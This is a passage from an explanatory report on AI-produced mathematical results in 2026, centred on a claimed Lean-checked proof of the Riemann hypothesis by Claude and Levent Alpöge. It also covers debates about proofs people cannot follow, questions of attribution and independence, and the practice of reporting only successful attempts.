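2. If some zero had a real part above ½, its wave would eventually break this limit. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, with real parts β and 1 − β. A zero below ½ would therefore have a partner above ½, so every real part is exactly ½.

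Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of that step. The argument is based on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement in which functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov's proof depends on multiplicity, which is roughly how many times a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with theta lifts, a known way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed chaining together about √x of these lifts, which Alpöge expected would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

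Alpöge contributed much more to this work than people did to the unit distance result. He had been trying to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to the setting where they might work. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. His timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October, so the work also built on another company's recent result. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas OpenAI released many results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

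It's harder to place this proof on the scale. In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A new connection would be a new combination of known parts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that the proof is such a combination. The long chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for a new concept, because it supplies something that whole numbers seemed to lack. But it could also be a known tool that nobody had thought of using so many times. Williams wrote in late November that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to say what new ideas it offers.

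### Proofs that nobody can follow

Some philosophers doubt that such a proof is worth much. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians have always needed proofs to be intelligible and shareable. A textbook proof lets readers see why a theorem is true, so at least in principle they don't have to take anyone's word for it. A formal proof spells out every step so that a machine can check it, whether or not anyone understands it. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider the common view that such proofs are the ideal, because they believe a proof should give people insight.

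Several mathematicians share part of this concern. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University trusts the computer's check of the Riemann proof but says he doesn't yet understand the proof (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math*). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, has said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Tao has urged mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about finding its "right proof".

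This is a good argument about what mathematicians should want, but it concerns what readers understand, and a result can be new even if nobody understands why it's true. The argument also doesn't apply to all AI proofs. The unit distance proof takes only a few pages for someone who knows graduate-level number theory, and Shankar called it a very "human" proof.

Unreadable proofs still make the question of this report harder to answer. Lean can check that every step is valid, but not whether an idea is new or comes from an old textbook in new notation. Somebody has to understand the argument to judge that. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo soon produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models, including a list of the published results that the proof uses (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The guide still relies on thirteen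 intermediate statements that it doesn't prove. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but left out the proof of one important bound. The Lean proof covers these gaps, so only their explanation is missing.

### Whether a discovery was independent

Even when a result is new to the public, a model may have had help from people who hadn't published yet. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved another famous open problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had started working on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

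Searching the training data couldn't settle such a dispute, because an unpublished method might reach a model through a person who mentions it in a prompt. A rumour might also persuade a company to use more computing power on one problem. "This method works" is a very short hint by Gowers's measure, but it could save years of trying other methods. People learn that a problem is worth attempting just by hearing that someone else is close to a solution. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing the full prompts and the dates of its attempts, but these wouldn't show how the people involved chose the problem.

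Conversely, a model can use published work without crediting it. Wood points out that the model's unit distance paper didn't properly cite several closely related ideas. Readers would assume that a human author who left out these citations didn't know the earlier work and had thought of the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a model that has probably trained on the earlier papers. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, says the model's reasoning suggests that it did use work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna on towers of number systems.

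### Counting the failures

Companies announce the problems their models solve and usually say little about the rest. Suppose one company tries 1,000 open problems and solves ten, while another picks ten in advance and solves them all. Both can publish ten correct proofs, but the second company's model is far more reliable. Daniel Litt, who also contributed to the unit distance paper, says that the best autonomous results have come from models working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood warns that the successes don't show how often a model has given a wrong proof.

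One success is enough to show that a model can produce something that wasn't in its training data, as long as luck is an unlikely explanation. The model's failures matter for judging whether it can do so regularly, and whether it chooses ideas well or only tries a great many of them.

The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence against the charge that companies pick out problems that happen to suit AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as saying that people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. Few expected it so soon. Williams reports that a group of skilled forecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that, by the end of 2026, AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

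However, naming a problem in advance doesn't limit the number of attempts. In one project, an AI agent worked on the Riemann hypothesis for six months, through more than 200 rounds of research, without finding a proof (*200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting*, 2026). In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had also failed to prove it. None of the 650 ideas from Claude's first round worked. In a second round, about 60 copies of the model working together found a related result about the zeta function.

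That by-product may do more than recombine known methods. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". The 650 failures suggest that Claude needed a lot of trial and error to find the idea, but they don't make it any less new, since human mathematicians also discard most of what they try. For most of the year's other results, nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts there were.
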